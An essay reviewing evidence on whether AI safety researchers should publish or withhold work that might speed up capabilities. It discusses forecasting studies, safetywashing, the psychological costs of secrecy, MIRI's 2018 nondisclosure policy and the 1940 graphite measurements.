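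Authors know their own work better than reviewers do. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers who had submitted several papers to ICML, another large conference, to rank their submissions by quality, then counted citations over 16 months. The papers that authors ranked highest received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked lowest. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had at least one author who ranked them first. This last result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an author ranking two papers at random would put any given one first half the time.

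Su and colleagues concluded that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. Among accepted papers, authors' favourites averaged 27.4 citations and their least favourites 13.8. The papers reviewers preferred averaged 25.6, and those they liked least 17.6. But a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions, strongly affects these averages. If each average covers one paper for each of the 280 authors, leaving that paper out removes the authors' lead, with averages of about 24 and 14 for authors and 26 and 14 for reviewers.

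Authors kept a clear lead among rejected papers, so they probably know something that reviewers miss. But if one paper can determine the result of a comparison involving 280 authors, a single author's record of successes and failures will be even less reliable.

Authors can be biased about their own papers, even though they know more about them. *Rejoinder* (2026), a later discussion of the same experiment, warns that optimism and strategic incentives affect people's predictions about their own work. Asking authors to rank their papers limits this problem, because they can't put every paper first. Ranking can't limit the bias of an author deciding whether to publish a single paper, who may also want the credit that publication brings.

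### How well experts predict which ideas will work

Anyone who worries that a paper will speed up AI as a side effect is predicting that somebody will use its result to build a better model. That prediction depends on an untested research idea, and most promising ideas in machine learning fail.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether experts can tell which ideas will succeed. For each of 45 pairs of competing ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, five researchers who knew the topic judged which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. The figure was still only 60% when counting just the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards.

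A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up related papers was right in 64.4% of the same cases. It gave only seven more correct answers than the experts, but it also did well on a much larger set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found a similar benefit from training a much smaller model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead asked which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations.

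| Test | Prediction | Experts | General-purpose model | Model trained on past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Which idea works better | 48.9% | – | 64.4% |
| Wen and colleagues, 1,585 pairs | Which idea works better | – | about 52% (GPT-4.1) | 77% |
| Mule and colleagues, 869 pairs | Which idea works better | – | 61.1% (GPT-5) | 77.1% |
| Tong and colleagues, 1,000 pairs | Which paper has more citations | – | 81.6% (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% |

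The rows are not directly comparable because Tong and colleagues used pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations, which leaves out the close calls. Still, a model given only the titles, abstracts and dates can often predict which paper will be cited more. Its accuracy also held up on papers published after its training data ended.

Influence therefore seems partly predictable, at least for models that have learned from many past cases. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found that past cases also helped models forecast how a training run would end. Access to a database of 1,726 earlier runs cut their error by 39%. Nobody has a comparable database of publication decisions that records whether publishing did more good than harm in each case, and for the reasons above, it would be very hard to build one.

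Thinking harder may not make up for the missing data. In *rTaste* (2026), six leading models designed small experiments and forecast the results. Reading and searching alone did not measurably improve a model's forecasts compared with those it made from only the original paper and the experimental plans. The study did not include human researchers, who might gain more from such reading.

Trying an idea out can change opinions of it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas written by either experts or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterwards. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI-written ideas and 0.63 for the human ones. Reviewers had expected the AI ideas to be more effective (6.00 to 4.83), but afterwards rated them slightly less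 effective (4.13 to 4.78). Similarly, an imagined misuse of a safety result may look convincing until somebody tries it.

AI systems are getting better at such predictions. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how well models predict the score of a machine-learning experiment before anyone runs it. It compared them with the simplest method, which is to assume that each experiment will score the same as the previous one. Random variation makes some error unavoidable, and models have closed half the gap between the simplest method's error and that minimum. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by about October 2030.

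People may do better than AI on broader questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 scientific events. People were better at judging whether an advance would happen, which approach would produce it and when. Judging when an advance will happen is similar to estimating lead time. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and people could do better than an old model and still be inaccurate.

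None of these tests covers whether a paper will help safety more than capabilities. Both safety and capabilities researchers cite papers, and an idea that works well may be useful to both. Someone could predict a paper's influence very well and still be unable to tell whether that influence will be good or bad.

### Measuring safety and capability separately

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wants authors to rely less on intuition and more on the kind of test mentioned in the previous section, which runs a new method on both safety and general benchmarks. He calls asking others to trust researchers' calculations and intuitions "a very unreliable standard of evidence in deep learning".

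Measurements can show how much safety improves as models become more accurate. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at noticing unusual images, but if that trend continued to perfect accuracy, they would score only about 88% at noticing them, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The rest would have to come from work aimed specifically at safety. In other areas, safety and accuracy rarely improve together. For example, almost no research on protecting classifiers against deliberately misleading images has made them more accurate on ordinary ones.

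A single goal can also combine safety and capability. Hendrycks divides truthfulness into having correct beliefs, expressing the right amount of confidence in them, and reporting them honestly. He counts the first as a capability and the other two as safety goals. A model can therefore score higher on a test of truthfulness just by knowing more.

Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues examined this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title refers to the risk that developers will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The researchers calculated general capability scores for dozens of language models and compared them with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability. Such benchmarks are poor measures of differential progress, but a particular method might still raise the safety score without raising capability.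 Finding out requires testing the same model with and without the method.

Even that test measures only what a method does to the model being studied, so it misses insights that other people build on later. Hendrycks once challenged critics to name a substantial advance that research into the workings of models had decisively influenced, and said the research's side effects on capabilities were "pretty much zero". Someone answered with Hyena, which drew on work on induction heads. Whether Hyena was substantial enough is debatable, but the test would have missed any such influence. Describing induction heads did not change any model, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown no gain in capability.

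Capability scores can also miss the effect of Goodfire's probes. A probe that only reads a model's activity doesn't change the model's scores, but it does affect the model when someone uses it as a reward in training. Unchanged scores are therefore only weak evidence that publication is safe, though a rise in scores is a good reason for caution.

### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

A good decision can turn out badly. An author may carefully estimate a 1% chance of serious harm and publish, and the harm may then happen. Another author may publish without thinking and cause no harm. Judged by outcomes, the careless author did better, but nobody should want to copy their method.

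Others can examine how an author decided, even if they cannot observe the consequences. They can check whether the author wrote down estimates beforehand, considered what safety researchers and engineers would otherwise do, allowed for rare disasters, and consulted anyone likely to disagree.

Some of the author's predictions can be tested too. Before publishing a result, an author might estimate the chance that a paper proposing a new model design will cite it within two years, or, before withholding one, the chance that another group will publish the same thing within one year. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so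 an author who averages more than that after a few dozen forecasts should be less confident.

Two people can also judge the same case independently, as the NeurIPS committees did. If they reach opposite decisions, either at least one has made a mistake or they value the consequences differently. Agreement is less informative because, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting the references. Two researchers from the same community may likewise both overestimate the danger of publishing, or both underestimate it.

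Inexperience can also distort these judgements. The forum post *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment* now has a note in which its author partly withdraws support for it. The author writes of having been "too new to the field to correctly judge" how dangerous a piece of research might be, and of having gone too far in avoiding even the slightest contribution to capabilities. Criticism from Neel Nanda prompted the change of mind. The author mentions no new evidence about the actual effects of publishing or withholding research.

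Better procedures still cannot establish how much harm a month of faster progress does, or how much safety work would make up for it. Two authors who disagree about that can both follow an excellent procedure and reach opposite decisions. A procedure also cannot establish that case-by-case judgement leads to better results than a blanket rule, because that depends on whether authors can tell the cases apart. The evidence suggests that authors can recognise influential work to some extent, but nobody has shown that they can tell in advance whether the influence will be harmful.

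Nanda thinks that tracking indirect effects is too hard to be worthwhile, even setting aside the strain it puts on people. He would instead ask whether a result directly helps someone improve capabilities without also adding to the understanding of models. Authors are more likely to be able to answer this narrower question before they publish, though some cases are still hard. For example, Nanda cites the induction-head work as having a direct effect on capabilities, but it also taught researchers a good deal about how language models work.

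## What does deciding each case cost the people who decide?

Part of the strain that Nanda mentions is the time it takes to decide. Some people also worry before deciding, or feel guilty afterwards about harm they may have done. Some researchers avoid whole topics, while others cannot decide and publish nothing. These problems call for different remedies, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from people describing their own experience.

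### Time

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment* suggests that a simple assessment of a paper should take only a few minutes. Nanda disagrees because the assessment would involve tracking indirect effects, which he finds too hard to predict even for his own work.

Careful groups assess even work with no obvious use. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In a 2018 post by Nate Soares and other MIRI staff, MIRI board member Anna Salamon says that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory was not dangerous before releasing it, even though the theory involved no practical engineering.

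Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, gives more detail in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue with the LessWrong users Bird Concept and Raemon. Soares was mentoring Kwa's team, which feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread through alignment researchers to companies such as OpenAI and speed up their work on capabilities.

In the comments, Kwa estimated this risk by multiplying two probabilities. He put the chance that the way of thinking was useful at 15%. He put the chance that a useful way of thinking would spread at 15% if the team was careful, and 50% if it talked to many people without publishing. His estimate was therefore about 2% to 8%. Earlier he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which gives about 7% to 23%. Kwa called all these numbers very rough and said it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance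 in such cases. He also thought the team had spent far too much time discussing how to make the estimate.

### Worry and paralysis

The people who worry most may be those whose research is least likely to do harm. Nanda often sees newcomers who work alone, without a mentor, and are very stressed about the harm their research might do. He thinks their first projects probably won't be good research, let alone advance capabilities by accident. He says some newcomers become paralysed, and that anxiety makes them more likely to give up on the field. Another commenter, who feared that alignment research had sped up AI considerably, agreed with him about newcomers but was far more concerned about experienced researchers. Nanda is describing people he has met and gives no figures.

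The *Security Mindset* post calls its author's own thinking inconsistent. While working on an idea, the author would think it might really help alignment, but when it was time to publish, the author would think it probably wasn't good enough to matter. A person can reasonably hope, though, that an idea is important while expecting that it isn't.

The author decided to show the idea to someone more experienced, and later wrote that so much caution had held back their own progress. Nobody can say how much further the author would have got otherwise, but they knew the field better by the time they made that judgement.

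In the comments, the author argued that newcomers should still be careful because they cannot undo a publication. The reply was that people cannot undo most internet comments either, so the decision should depend on how large the consequences are likely to be. In the simple model, the expected harm of a typical first project is close to zero, and an author loses little by publishing it without an assessment.

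Asking for advice can cause anxiety too. Nanda says he would publish fewer blog posts if he felt he had to show each one to someone like Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher.

### Guilt about earlier work

A researcher can also feel responsible for work that is already public. Michael Nielsen worked mainly on AI from 2011 to 2015 and later came to doubt that this had been wise. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) writes that the conflict was "sometimes gut-wrenching", because science was part of his identity as well as his job. He considered changing careers and taking his book about neural networks offline, but decided that such steps would be short-sighted and reflexive.

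Removing the book would probably have achieved little, since many people had already read it. Nielsen was also asking whether he should work on science and technology at all. Even a perfect method for judging whether a single publication does more harm than good would not have answered that.

### Ideas that researchers avoid

Avoidance may be the most serious of these burdens because it can prevent useful research. The best-known description comes from a 2018 MIRI post, in which Soares gives it as one reason for keeping research private by default. He wrote that researchers need to work without "walls within their own heads".

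MIRI's researchers were trying to clarify basic concepts such as optimisation, and nobody can foresee what other people will build on an insight into them five or ten years later. Researchers who mean to work in public have to consider those consequences early, often before mentioning an idea to colleagues. They usually haven't had time to do so, and many therefore "flinch away" from having the idea. By looking only for ideas that are certainly safe to share, they also rule out those that are only probably safe, which Soares thought might include most of the deep insights MIRI wanted.

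MIRI tried closed retreats and research rooms. Everybody there knew that no idea would leave the group, except perhaps after a long, irritating approval process that everyone supported. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely.

This is self-report, and MIRI describes no comparison group. People might have more ideas at any retreat because they are away from their ordinary work. Another explanation, which MIRI offers in the post, is that researchers spend a surprising amount of effort imagining how their work will look to others. A closed retreat removes that distraction as well as the fear of doing harm. A better test would compare closed retreats with open ones and have somebody judge the ideas that came out of them, since people who feel free to think don't necessarily have better ideas.

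Avoidance can also be deliberate. One alignment researcher, funded by MIRI but not bound by its policy, wrote that they publish the vast majority of their work because they never pursue a line of inquiry that seems likely to increase risk. Nanda similarly thinks most research that would do direct harm if published isn't worth doing. Choosing projects this way avoids many later decisions, but researchers have to choose when they know least about what they will find.

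### Does fear distort the estimates?

In the October 2023 thread, 307th argued that three psychological biases make people too reluctant to risk speeding up AI. The first is loss aversion, which makes the fear of increasing the danger from AI stronger than the joy of reducing it. The second is status quo bias, which makes people who do something about AI seem more responsible for the problem than people who do nothing. The third is that fear makes vague harms seem more plausible.

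Byrnes suggested the principle "first, do no harm" as a further motive, but didn't say whether he accepted it. Even if fear does inflate estimates of harm, an author can lower the estimates instead of leaving timelines out altogether, which Byrnes objected to.

The status quo bias that 307th describes resembles what psychologists call omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than harm done by failing to act. Publishing is an act, and withholding usually feels like an omission, so this bias would favour withholding. The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If judgements follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that people judge the average harmful act more harshly than about 67% of harmful omissions.

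The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame, and there were some signs of publication bias. Authors may well blame themselves more for publishing than for withholding, but there is less evidence that this changes what they do. Someone who accepts "first, do no harm" as a moral principle would also not consider the difference a mistake.

Research on anxiety gives 307th's third point some support. Hengen and Alpers (2019), in *What's the Risk?*, surveyed 630 people online about spiders, snakes and everyday fears. More fearful people did not rate their chance of encountering what they feared any higher, but they overestimated how badly the encounter would go. An anxious author might likewise be right about how many engineers will read a paper and wrong about how much harm they will do with it. But deciding whether to publish is very different from meeting a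 spider, and a survey cannot show whether fear causes the overestimate.

Experiments have given weaker results. In one of the three studies in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, researchers made some participants feel fear and others anger, and found no overall difference in how they estimated risks. In an exploratory analysis, participants who mentally distanced themselves from the emotion felt less fear and gave more optimistic estimates, though optimistic estimates are not necessarily more accurate.

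*Catastrophizing and Risk-Taking* used a game in which players pump up a virtual balloon and risk bursting it. People who tend to imagine the worst pumped less, but only in the version where players lost little if the balloon burst. The paper also suggests that anxious people who take fewer risks may learn less about them, which could make them avoid risks even more. Similarly, an author who never publishes sees no results that could correct an exaggerated fear.

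None of these studies asked scientists to judge their own research. Authors also have reasons to underestimate harm, such as wanting credit. These reasons might partly offset the excessive caution or outweigh it, so an author who knows about all these biases still doesn't know which way to correct.

### Does a fixed rule remove the burden?

A rule to publish everything would remove the decisions, but an author who believes some papers are dangerous might still feel guilty about following it. Under a rule to withhold, people have the strain of keeping secrets and still have to decide what the rule covers.

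Kwa's team believed they needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the group, but could share their own as they saw fit. But the project's purpose was to learn how Soares thought, so the team's own ideas were hard to separate from his. Before sharing anything, members would have needed a long conversation about which insights had come from which, and this discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares later said he had left such decisions to the judgement of one team member, Vivek Hebbar, and that perhaps the others had not realised this.

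Secrecy also delayed criticism. When the team finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa thought the team should have shared more, but Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in those months than in any other part of his life. Both were disappointed with what the project achieved.

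Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes much more serious distress in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation with close ties to MIRI. Taylor says that researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, saying that discussing it would make it arrive sooner. She came to fear that she could do enormous harm just by thinking in certain ways, and she had a psychotic episode in October 2017.

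In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor wrote that MIRI's secrecy rules had contributed to the episode and had also hidden the information she needed to judge whether the rules were necessary. But a psychiatrist who commented on her first post blamed drugs and the influence of a social circle hostile to MIRI. Taylor rejected much of this, though she too named several causes besides secrecy.

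One contested case is not enough to establish that secrecy causes mental illness. Another commenter noted that people with government security clearances routinely work under similar rules. But most of them don't also believe that an ordinary conversation could help end the world, and an employer who tells staff that it could should expect some of them to become very distressed.

Studies of ordinary workplaces have found much milder effects, and some good ones. *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) analysed a 2016 survey of about 8,400 US federal employees. Those whose jobs required secrecy reported slightly more stress, by 0.057 points on a five-point scale, and found their work more meaningful, by 0.128 points. They were about as satisfied with their jobs as other employees. Secret work may be more meaningful for reasons other than secrecy.

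In another of the paper's studies, 460 employees recalled a secret, either their employer's or one about a coworker. Among those recalling an employer's secret, people who had to keep it from some colleagues felt more isolated than people who only had to keep it from outsiders, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A ban on discussing projects with colleagues is therefore likely to be harder on staff than a ban on publishing.

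These figures apply better to a blanket rule than to case-by-case judgement. Slepian and colleagues studied secrets that employers require people to keep, whereas Byrnes chooses what to withhold and remains responsible for the choice. He can also change his mind at any time, which may make it harder to stop thinking about the decision. Columbia News' *Keeping Secrets* describes earlier research by Slepian and Malia Mason, who found that people's minds wander to their secrets far more often than they have to hide them, and that this affected well-being more than the hiding did.

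### Changing the policy or sharing the decision

An author's distress is rarely enough reason to change a publication policy. If a paper could bring dangerous AI closer, sparing its author a few weeks of distress would not justify releasing it. Lost research is a better reason to change the policy, because it should be weighed alongside the benefits and harms of publishing.

Newcomers should not have to assess their first projects in detail, because the likely harm is tiny and the worry may drive away people who would have done useful work later. The risk of losing research is also a reason to assess an idea when somebody proposes to release it, rather than when somebody first thinks of it. MIRI said that waiting until then helped its researchers. A group can do this without adopting MIRI's default of withholding, since even one that publishes nearly everything can let its members talk privately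 first. If the problem is that researchers flinch from ideas, they need a period of privacy, though perhaps only a short one.

Worry and guilt are better reasons to share the decision. A colleague who is less afraid can check whether the author has exaggerated the harm, and one who will get no credit for the paper can check whether the author has played it down. Slepian has also found that confiding a secret to even one person brings some relief, according to Columbia Magazine's *The Secret Research That Could Make You Healthier*. His co-author Nir Halevy recommends that companies arrange for colleagues who share a secret to spend time together, in *Maintaining company confidentiality simultaneously hurts and helps workers' well-being* (2024). Independent researchers have no such colleagues and would have to find somebody they trust.

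An author can also leave the decision entirely to a reviewer, who then takes on most of the responsibility but may understand the work less well. Kwa's and Taylor's accounts suggest that people cope badly with restrictions when they cannot interpret them or see the reasons for them, so a reviewer should explain a refusal as fully as secrecy allows. It would also help if answering requests for review were part of the reviewer's job, because a nervous newcomer is unlikely to interrupt a famous researcher to ask about a first blog post.

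## What speaks for withholding everything?

People who want to withhold whole classes of research argue that authors who decide one paper at a time will publish too much, because the harm is much harder to see than the benefit.

### The general argument

An author usually cannot foresee who will build on a result. The researchers who described induction heads, for example, did not set out to inspire the H3 architecture, but their work did. Being careful helps an author foresee such uses only a little. Because publication is irreversible, this uncertainty favours waiting.

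Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, and they have more money and computing power. So if a paper is equally useful to both groups, most of the people who use it will be trying to build more powerful models. Small effects also add up. If 1,000 alignment papers each brought AGI forward by a day, together they would bring it forward by 2.7 years, even though no single paper would have a noticeable effect.

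However, small gains in safety add up too. The fact that small effects add up is a good reason not to ignore them, but it favours withholding only if the typical paper does more harm than good.

The fact that more people work on capabilities than on safety does not establish that everything should be withheld. If the aim is to solve alignment before anybody builds a dangerous system, a paper's effect on each field should be measured in proportion to the field's size. Suppose 100 people work on safety and 1,000 on capabilities, and a paper saves each field five person-years of work. Safety gains 5% of a year's work and capabilities only 0.5%. If the paper instead makes every researcher in both fields 1% more productive, both fields speed up by 1%.

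The larger field's size matters only if that field gets more out of each idea, perhaps because it can afford to test ideas on large models. Otherwise, the argument depends on Soares's view that alignment needs years of work done in sequence, in which case speeding up both fields equally could still leave too little time.

### Leake's plea to stop publishing

In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) makes the strictest well-known case for withholding everything. Leake, who co-founded the alignment organisation Orthogonal and heads its research, asked people to share their AI research, and even their ideas, only in private with alignment researchers they trust.

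Leake argues that research hardly ever helps only alignment, because any design for an aligned AI is just a few changes away from an unaligned one. Publication may also mostly help people outside alignment, because alignment researchers already have more of the ideas they need if they reason better on average.

Leake rejected the excuse that an idea is already public, since drawing more attention to it can still do harm. Leake also thought a contribution's small size was no excuse if it points in the wrong direction. Leake knew of no suitable private channel for sharing research and advised people to keep it to themselves, suggesting that anyone who found this too hard could stop thinking about AI and do something else. Leake accepted that this would make alignment harder to solve, but thought open publication was worse.

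In the comments, Leake was less strict. The post was meant to make people weigh a decision that many made out of habit. Leake also thought research on what goals an AI should have was generally good to publish, unlike research on how to give an AI those goals. Even this rule has an exception, so somebody has to decide which papers are exempt.

Habryka defended part of the argument, saying that research that makes a model do what its developer wants in the short term also makes the model more profitable, which attracts investment in stronger models. He thought such research did little to make very capable systems safe.

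The alignment researcher Leo Gao replied that it is very hard to find an idea that helps capabilities a lot, and almost as hard to persuade busy people to try it. Researchers have more ideas than they can test, so knowing which ones are correct is what's valuable. The finding that experts picked the better idea no more often than chance supports his view. Another commenter added that proving a training method is better takes experiments designed for that purpose, so a safety researcher who runs them should notice what they are doing.

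These replies work well for untested ideas but less well for a paper like Goodfire's on hallucinations, which reports a method and evidence that it improves a model.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, answered the argument from numbers with a calculation. Suppose capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one and are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by 10% at most. Suppose that they instead stopped publishing, and that this slowed safety research by 50%. The accidental side effects of safety research should speed up capabilities less than everybody switching would, so withholding everything looks like it would slow safety research more than capabilities research.

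The conclusion depends on the figure of 50%, which Greenblatt only assumed, and on safety researchers having no special talent for capabilities research. One commenter offered RLHF as a counterexample, but Greenblatt doubted that it was one and pointed to Christiano's review of RLHF's effects.

### MIRI's policy of 2018

Leake was addressing individuals, but MIRI had already tried something similar as an organisation and explained its policy publicly in November 2018. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because it "generates data" about the consequences.

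MIRI would keep most results internal by default, and would usually release one because it expected a specific benefit to safety. One researcher with a separate agenda discussed it with MIRI, and they agreed it was a reasonable exception to the default.

The policy mainly concerned a programme that MIRI began in 2017. Nearly all current AI models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI was looking for an alternative that people could understand and align from the start. It called its general aim "deconfusion", by which it meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

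Nate Soares and his colleagues used two examples from mathematics to explain why they could not tell whether such work was safe to share. One is interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the small errors that arise when computers round numbers by calculating a lower and an upper bound for each result. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so inventing it carries no risk of speeding up AI. If MIRI's insights were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

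By contrast, nobody can sort pictures of cats with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about the theory. But researchers relied on probability and statistics to discover machine learning, and they still use them to think about their algorithms. An insight of this kind might improve AI many years later, in ways its discoverers could not have predicted. MIRI did not know which kind of insight it would find, so it favoured long delays.

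This worry is smaller if AGI is very near, because a new theory would have little time to influence how people build it. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

The other reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas takes time. Soares compared its work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but needed hundreds of pages to convey it. James Clerk Maxwell later put the same understanding into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations, and Soares thought most AI researchers could likewise wait for MIRI's ideas to mature. MIRI also believed privacy helped its researchers think freely.

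Soares listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try working with them.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights.
- MIRI would get less criticism and fewer ideas from outsiders.
- Donors would have less evidence that its work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

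MIRI planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment. It worried little about slowing down other researchers, since few of them were using its early ideas, and it expected to bear the remaining drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it needed money less urgently and had come to see outreach as a job for others. It predicted that the policy would, on balance, significantly speed up its research.

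The policy also had drawbacks for people who had no say in it. A doctoral student who planned a dissertation on closely related problems understood MIRI's reasons, but expected to find it frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had.

### What became of the research

At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the research.

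In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee looked back on an ambitious research push that seems to be the same programme, though the employee dated it to 2020 and 2021. The employee thought it had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. A critic there said that withholding most of one's work was a poor basis for asking the public for money, a problem MIRI had foreseen. The employee replied that people overestimate how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. The employee thought MIRI suits donors who will pay for unusual projects without a full justification of each.

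In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It had come to think that alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time, and public concern about AI had grown more than it expected. It did not mention secrecy as a reason for the change.

One insider, Thomas Kwa, did criticise the secrecy. In his 2023 dialogue with Bird Concept and colleagues, he said "we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security). He was referring to the team that Soares mentored, not the programme that began in 2017. Soares had kept most of his detailed ideas even from this team, because he considered the ideas close to capabilities insights and thought the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sharing them.

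Kwa drew the opposite conclusion from the team's poor prospects. A team that is stuck probably has no dangerous secrets, and it needs outside help more. He also thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so a team could work in the open until it had impressive results and only then go private.

None of this shows whether the 2018 policy was a mistake. Ambitious research usually fails, whether or not it is secret. If secrecy raised the chance of success for a project like MIRI's from 10% to 15%, the project would still fail 85% of the time instead of 90%, so one failure is almost no evidence of which policy is better. The same would be true if secrecy lowered the chance. MIRI's prediction that secrecy would speed up its research looks doubtful, because Soares named slow progress as a reason for giving up, but nobody knows how fast the work would have gone without secrecy.

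Outsiders also cannot judge how much harm the policy prevented, because they do not know what MIRI found. The failure of the research suggests there was little to misuse, but a theory that fails as a route to alignment can still contain an idea that improves ordinary AI.

The clearest lesson is that withholding failed research makes it harder for other people to study it and avoid the same mistake, a drawback MIRI did not list. Even Soares could not say whether the theory was flawed, and few outsiders could help him find out. Another group could spend years on the same idea. Clark's hope that the policy would generate data has mostly not been met, partly because secrecy hides the data.

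### Closing a field once it becomes powerful

Soares took a narrower position on interpretability in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He called interpretability some of the best safety research that many people can do in small steps. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI, and he thought that making its research private would hinder its growth. But he expected the field to discover serious capability improvements before it became good enough to make a real difference to safety, and he thought it would have to go private before those discoveries.

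He wanted researchers to work together after that, in a network of people from many organisations who promise not to use their understanding to advance capabilities and who share everything freely with one another. He thought it much more important to stop open publication of work aimed directly at capabilities.

This avoids much of what is wrong with Leake's proposal. A young field stays open while its results are weak, and its members can still criticise each other's work after it closes. But it is hard to know when to close. Soares named no test and left the trade-off to the researchers. A defender of MIRI's policy observed that by the time people know they have a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start keeping secrets. Goodfire published its work on hallucinations in 2026, although it is just the sort of result that might have led Soares's network to go private.

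One commenter thought Soares underestimated the harm of keeping research private because he imagined interpretability as a search for a few great insights. It might instead develop as car engineering did, through thousands of small changes by people who used the cars. Interpretability would then be a set of everyday tools, which few people could improve if they were secret. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier in exchange for every developer being able to look inside their models and routinely doing so. Another commenter worried that if cautious researchers stop publishing, the people who continue will be those who think that more capable systems align themselves.

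### The graphite measurements of 1940

The graphite measurements are a rare case in which historians can partly judge the effect of withholding research. The kind of nuclear reactor physicists were considering in 1940 needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was an obvious candidate if carbon absorbed few enough neutrons.

In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Herbert Anderson measured this more accurately at Columbia University in New York. By June, physicists had concluded that uranium and graphite probably offered the easiest way to a chain reaction, according to the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Szilard had been raising his concerns with colleagues at Columbia since he heard about the discovery of fission in January 1939 (Physics Today, 1976), and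 he now wanted to keep the carbon measurement secret. Fermi disliked the idea, but the group did not publish it.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured neutron absorption in German graphite and found it too high for a reactor. The German project gave up on graphite the following year and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. In the usual account, Bothe had made a mistake that the Germans would have caught if the American figures had been published, so Szilard's secrecy helped to prevent a German reactor.

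*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this. It uses modern data to recalculate the wartime results for how readily graphite captures neutrons, measured in millibarns. The figure is about 3.2 for pure carbon, 4.1 for the best American graphite and 7.7 for the graphite that Bothe tested. Bothe had reported 9.2, mainly because he, like Fermi, used an incorrect value for how carbon scatters neutrons.

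Most of the difference came from impurities, mainly boron. Bothe's graphite contained the equivalent of 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 in the best American graphite. He was wrong about carbon itself, but Park and colleagues conclude that he was right about the graphite Germany could make. The Americans succeeded because they made their graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's leading manufacturer had imported American petroleum coke until January 1940 and later had to use coke made from coal. According to EPJ, a publisher of physics journals, tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi as much as Bothe, and the purer coke turned up only later that year.

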